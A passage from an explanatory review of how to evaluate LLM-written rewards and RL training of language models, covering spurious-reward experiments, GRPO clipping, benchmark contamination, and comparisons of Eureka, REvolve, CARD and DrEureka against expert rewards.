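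Training on the human-written reward also had opposite effects on the two models. For maths, this reward gives 1 if the number is correct and 0 otherwise. After training, Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 60.5% to 42.4%, while Qwen's rose from 32.0% to 95.3%. Before training, Qwen probably often failed to present its answer in the expected form, since it is unlikely to have learned that much school arithmetic from a few thousand examples. Llama's drop may come from the rewards for the other tasks, since each model trained on all four areas together.

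RLAR can add tools as new queries arrive, so the EvoRS control, training from scratch with the finished reward system, would be useful here too.

### Random and incorrect rewards

A stricter test is to replace the reward with one that carries no information about whether the answer is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, under five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

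| Response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It has the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer chosen in advance | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The total gain from the correct reward splits into two parts:

29.1 = 21.4 (random reward) + 7.7 (correct reward over random reward)

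About three quarters of the improvement was therefore possible without any information about correctness. Someone who compared the trained model only with the untrained one could report a gain of more than 20 points from a new reward that was no better than a coin toss.

The random reward is the cleaner control because the incorrect reward still contains some information. The incorrect reward is given for matching a wrong answer taken from the model's own majority votes. Many of these answers are close to the truth, and the model has to produce a readable answer to match one. Training with the incorrect reward also used only the questions on which the majority vote was wrong, so its gain is not strictly comparable with the others.

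#### Results for other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. The OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct answers and changed little with random or incorrect rewards. Llama models also gained little or got worse under the uninformative rewards. One of these models was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Ahmadi and colleagues used, so a random extra term is less likely to have produced their 22-point gain.

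A test with partly wrong rewards points the same way. If a checker rewards a share p of wrong answers and rejects a share q of right ones at random, the useful signal shrinks by this factor:

1 − p − q

Reversing 40% of rewards leaves 0.2 times the original average reward signal, and reversing half leaves none. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. It learned nothing when 50% were reversed, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The experiment used PPO and a general-purpose Qwen model, and the 50% result shows that random rewards do not help every Qwen model under every algorithm.

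### Why can a random reward help?

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before this training. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with the random reward raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, which is a rise of nearly half the 21-point gain.

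A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin with a sentence saying it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because the code that model wrote did not help it solve problems.

Code explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. Correct rewards still worked. With correct rewards and no penalty for code, the model first used more code and later less, as its reasoning in words improved. The 7.7-point difference may therefore understate how much the model learned from the correct reward.

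Rewards assigned by coin toss give every kind of response an average advantage of zero, so it is harder to see why they would favour one habit over another. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. The probability can fall to the lower limit but can never reach the upper one, because it cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore restrict random decreases but not random increases, so likely tokens tend to become even more likely.

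When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs without clipping still improved by chance, so a single successful run with random rewards is weak evidence that the rewards caused the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's responses are.

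### Memorised answers and low starting scores

Qwen models may already have been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs that the Qwen2.5 training data contained widely used benchmarks. They wrote a generator for new arithmetic problems of any length. On these problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains beyond the untrained model's limit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This would explain why a model already trained on the problems could still start with a modest score.

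Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a maths competition for school students, fit this objection. On the 2024 questions, the random reward raised the score by 10.2 points and the correct one by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

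*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes that contamination is the main cause, because its training questions do not appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But it notes that Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination from MATH, so clean training questions do not rule out contamination on MATH-500.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. So better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced the same improvement without training. Starting scores also differ between the studies in this section. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% on MATH-500 before training in the tests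 by Shao and colleagues, but 4.8% in the reversed-reward experiment.

Newer work suggests that a model's response to random rewards depends on more than its family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical responses and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The results of training on strings of random tokens also depended heavily on whether a maths instruction came first. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. One failed test with random rewards therefore does not show that a model family is immune to them.

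A similar control works without changing the model's weights. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B revised its answers after reading reward messages in its prompt. It was less accurate with uninformative messages than with real ones, but more accurate than with no messages.

### Which controls carry over from robotics?

The comparison arms used for robots remain useful, but most need changes.

| Control | Change for language models |
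|---|---|
| Unrevised human-written reward | None, if both rewards get the same starting model, questions and steps |
| Retuned weights and settings | Also tune the prompt and sampling settings; the reward's overall scale cancels out in GRPO |
| Best-of-N sampling | Count generated tokens as well as steps, because some rewards lead to longer responses |
| Untrained agent | Test it with a good prompt and flexible answer parsing |
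| New training seeds | Also use new questions |
| Several tasks | Also use several model families |

New seeds can generate new episodes in a simulator, but they are not enough for a maths benchmark because its list of questions is fixed. Ahmadi and colleagues could have set aside 1,000 of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions to rank the candidates and used the test set only once, at the end.

Contamination can affect a comparison between two rewards even when both train the same model, because one reward may encourage the model to recall memorized answers more than the other does. Testing on newly generated problems, or on exams written after the model's training data cutoff, reduces this risk.

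The lay summary in the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a standard control, along with tests on several model families. When a search revises an expert's reward, a fully random reward would remove the expert's terms too. A closer control keeps those terms and shuffles only the new term's scores among the responses to each question. The shuffled scores have the same values and average but no longer depend on what each response contains. If the shuffled version also raises accuracy above 43.8% in the study by Ahmadi and colleagues, the new term's content cannot explain the whole gain. This run would take 40 to 50 minutes, the same as any other candidate.

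## Does a higher score mean a better reward?

A revised reward can outscore the expert's in a fair comparison and still serve the expert's purposes less well. The search keeps the reward that leads to the highest score on the task metric, but the expert's reward may also include terms for things the metric leaves out, such as smooth motion, safety or low energy use. A revision can raise the score by weakening or dropping those terms.

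### Removing a penalty

Suppose a robot has to run, the metric is its speed v, and running uses v² units of energy per second. The expert wants a fast robot that does not drain its battery, and writes:

R = v − 0.1v²

This reward is highest at v = 5. A revision then deletes the penalty, leaving R = v, and the robot's top speed is 8. If training finds the best policy for each reward, the results are:

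| Training reward | Speed (the metric) | Energy per second | Energy per unit of distance | Score under the expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Without penalty | 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.6 |

The search would keep the revision, and its developers could report a 60% improvement. But the robot now uses over two and a half times as much energy per second and scores worse on the expert's own formula.

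A reward can score higher on Eureka's metrics without being better. For the running humanoid, the metric counts only the distance gained since the last step. For most of the two-handed tasks, the metric only checks whether a position or angle has passed a threshold.

Eureka's prompt may add to the problem, because it allows GPT-4 to drop any term that hardly changes during training. If an agent learns early to avoid collisions, a collision penalty will be near zero at almost every checkpoint and look useless in the training feedback. In one humanoid search that started from scratch, the posture term stayed between 3.25 and 3.31 at all ten checkpoints, and GPT-4 concluded that it had little impact. A humanoid that stayed upright would produce the same numbers. GPT-4 rescaled the term, but the prompt also allowed deleting it.

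A search does not always weaken penalties that the metric ignores, since a penalty can also help the agent learn. In the best PPO result from Dierkes and colleagues' humanoid search, for example, the weight on joint forces was 0.10 times the weight on distance, compared with 0.08 in the default reward.

To check for lost aims, researchers can measure each of the expert's terms separately for both agents. The total is less informative because some terms, like the contact bonus in the table-wiping task, may exist only to help learning. The expert therefore has to say which terms are real aims. The search can then treat those as limits:

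choose R to maximise F(A(R)), subject to C(A(R)) ≤ c

C is the quantity being limited, such as energy use, and c is its highest acceptable value. If c is 25 units per second, the search would reject the revision in the example.

### Do people prefer the agent with the highest score?

Ma and colleagues tested this on a humanoid learning to run, using the version of Eureka in which a person types the feedback. GPT-4 wrote the rewards from scratch, one per round instead of 16. The first agent moved in squat jumps and a later one hopped on one foot, so the person kept asking for upright running. Four rounds of comments led to the final reward.

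Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order. One showed the agent trained with human feedback, and the other showed the agent trained on the best reward Eureka had found using the metric. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the agent trained with human feedback, although it was 26% slower (5.58 against 7.53). Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

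If people had no preference on average, a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. However, all 20 users judged the same two agents, and another training seed might have produced a different gait. The study shows that most users wanted more than speed, but it cannot show whether Eureka had lost something that the expert's reward contained, because users did not see an agent trained on that reward.

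Sometimes the expert's reward also fails to capture the task's aim. When the task was to push a package gently to a target, agents kicked or threw it whether they were trained on the expert's reward or Eureka's.

### Human judgements as the selection signal: REvolve

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) replaced the metric with human judgements and included the expert's reward in the comparison. The tasks were driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. GPT-4 wrote its rewards from scratch, so the human-written ones were only baselines.

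The search has seven rounds, each with 16 candidates. After an agent has trained on each candidate, the selection works as follows:

1. Ten evaluators each watch 20 pairs of video clips, choose the better clip in each pair and tick what they liked or what needs improvement.
2. An Elo system, the method used to rate chess players, turns these choices into a score for each reward.
3. The search picks rewards to build on, favouring those with high scores. GPT-4 receives them with the evaluators' comments, then changes one term or combines terms from two rewards.

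After the search, new evaluators compared the best agents from each method. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka with human judgements, and both systems with hand-written metrics and automatic feedback. The table shows the final Elo ratings.

| Reward | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human judgements | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, hand-written metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
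| Eureka, human judgements | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, hand-written metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The expert's reward came last on every task. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points means that people should prefer the higher-rated agent in this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

REvolve with human judgements led the expert's reward by 178 or 179 rating points on each task, which means people would be expected to prefer its agents 74% of the time. When Eureka selected rewards by the hand-written metric, its agents beat the expert's on that metric but led by only 14 to 28 points in the human ratings, or 52 to 54%. The true preferences may be stronger than these percentages suggest, because every agent started at 1500 and ratings stay close together when there are few comparisons. Hazra and colleagues also ran each search with only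 two seeds.

In the driving comparison, Hazra and colleagues chose the weights of the expert's reward by an exhaustive grid search, a control that the main Eureka experiments lack. The agent trained on that reward still came last, so better weights for the expert's terms would probably not have been enough to match the other methods, although a grid search can miss good combinations.

Human judgements also led to higher scores on the hand-written metrics in all three tasks, whereas in the Eureka user study the preferred agent was slower. Because the evaluators also commented on what to improve, the gain could come from better feedback, better selection or both. Testing a version that uses the evaluators' choices but not their comments would separate these effects.

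Human selection takes a lot of viewing time. Ten people judging 20 pairs each make 200 judgements per round, or 1,400 over seven rounds. Each clip lasts 30 to 40 seconds, so watching both clips in every pair one after the other would take 23 to 31 hours in total. Short clips also miss some important problems. An evaluator may notice a jerky turn, but probably not high energy use or a fault that causes one crash a day.

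### Success and failure as preferences: CARD

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system that uses preferences from the task's own success signal to avoid training on poor reward revisions. A language model writes the first reward from scratch, an agent trains on it, and CARD stores some of the agent's successful and failed attempts. It then scores the stored attempts with each revised reward. If enough of the successful attempts score higher than the failed ones, a new agent trains on the revision. Otherwise, the language model receives the comparison as feedback and tries again.

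Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World and ManiSkill2 benchmarks. Agents trained on its rewards did at least about as well as those trained on the experts' rewards on ten tasks, and clearly better on three of those. CARD used one language-model answer per round for two rounds, far fewer than Eureka.

A weakness of CARD's scoring rule is that it compares the average reward per step, while the agent maximises the total. CARD uses the average because successful attempts usually end earlier. Suppose a successful attempt earns 0.8 per step for 40 steps, and a failed one earns 0.4 per step for 200 steps. CARD ranks the successful attempt first, but the totals are 32 and 80, so the agent has a reason to avoid finishing. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the totals are about 26 and 35, so the failed attempt still earns more.

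The rule also cannot capture aims beyond success, because it treats all successful attempts as equally good. In a Lunar Lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a domain expert compared 148 pairs of video clips. When both landings succeeded, the expert considered efficiency, for example by preferring the faster landing.

The coefficient in that paper's title measures how well a reward's ranking of attempts agrees with a domain expert's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which practitioners used it to choose among rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid world. The coefficient could reveal, without a training run, that a revision has dropped an aim such as efficiency. But it doesn't show whether an agent can learn from the reward, so it can't replace training.

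### Safety instructions and real robots: DrEureka

DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, includes safety instructions in the prompt and tests the trained policies on real robots. Hazra and colleagues cite its balancing task with a four-legged robot as evidence that rewards designed in simulation can work on hardware.

Hardware tests can reveal problems that a simulated metric misses. A simulated robot can jerk its joints thousands of times without damage, but a real one may overheat or break. A safety instruction may lead the language model to write safer rewards, but if the search selects only by task score, it may still choose the least safe one.

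Success on a real robot also doesn't by itself show that a new reward is better than the expert's. To show that, researchers would have to train agents on each reward, run them on the same robot, and record falls, joint forces and energy use as well as the task score.

### Is a good metric as hard to write as a good reward?

Hazra and colleagues raise a more basic objection to searches that rely on a metric. They say that anyone who can write a good metric could arguably write a good reward just as easily. If so, the search is unnecessary when the metric is good, and it optimises the wrong thing when the metric is bad.

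The usual reply is that judging an outcome can be easier than guiding an agent towards it. In CatchUnderarm, the metric is a single distance check, but the reward has to help two untrained hands learn to throw and catch, which requires choosing and balancing several quantities. Kettle also had a simple metric, and the experts' rewards for both tasks led to low success rates, so for tasks like these a good metric was easier to write than a good reward.

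The objection is stronger when the quality of behaviour matters as much as the end result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a goal such as running with a stable gait is hard to express mathematically. The REvolve study's driving metric covers collisions, speed and distance, so its designers had to balance several aims, much as they would when designing a reward.

One driving result shows how misleading such a metric can be. In a test with heavy traffic, the REvolve agent lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000 and scored 0.68, while a human driver completed all 1,000 and scored 0.75. A person watching both drives would probably see a much larger difference. Hazra and colleagues used human judgements for selection because people can often recognise good driving without being able to write a formula for it.

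### Does the reward work with another algorithm?

Even with a perfect metric, a score measures how well a reward works with a particular training algorithm and its settings. Suppose a reward gives 0.1 for every step near a door handle and 5 for opening the door, which ends the episode. Staying near the handle forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95 that is 2, so the agent earns more by opening the door. At γ = 0.99 it is 10, so the agent earns more by waiting. A search that used γ = 0.95 could select this reward, which would fail for someone training with γ = 0.99.

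Booth and colleagues tested rewards with different learning algorithms in the hungry-thirsty world. They found that rewards can be overfitted to the algorithm and hyperparameters used to design them, so a reward may do well with those but worse with others. They found similar evidence when they watched people design rewards, so an expert's reward can have the same problem.

These results suggest a simple test. Let A be the training algorithm used in the search and B a different one, such as SAC instead of PPO. Researchers train new agents on both rewards with both algorithms and compare the leads:

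lead with A = F(A(R_new)) − F(A(R_human))

lead with B = F(B(R_new)) − F(B(R_human))

If the new reward loses its lead under B, its advantage depends on A. It may still be useful to someone who will only train with A. B can also be the same algorithm with other settings, or training in another simulator. If B is a different algorithm, its settings need tuning for both rewards, because a poor result may otherwise come from unsuitable settings.

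Eureka's main results come from one algorithm and one simulator. Ma and colleagues ran a new search for the MuJoCo humanoid, so that result provides little evidence about whether a finished reward transfers.

Hazra and colleagues came closer to such a test by training new agents from scratch in two unfamiliar driving environments, using the rewards from the original search. REvolve's reward did better than Eureka's and the expert's in both environments. In heavy traffic, agents trained with REvolve's reward scored 0.68, compared with 0.57 for Eureka's and 0.48 for the expert's. REvolve's advantage carried over to new roads and traffic, but they did not test it with another training algorithm.

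Testing one more algorithm would add little to the compute a search uses. With five seeds for each of the two rewards, the test takes ten training runs plus any tuning.
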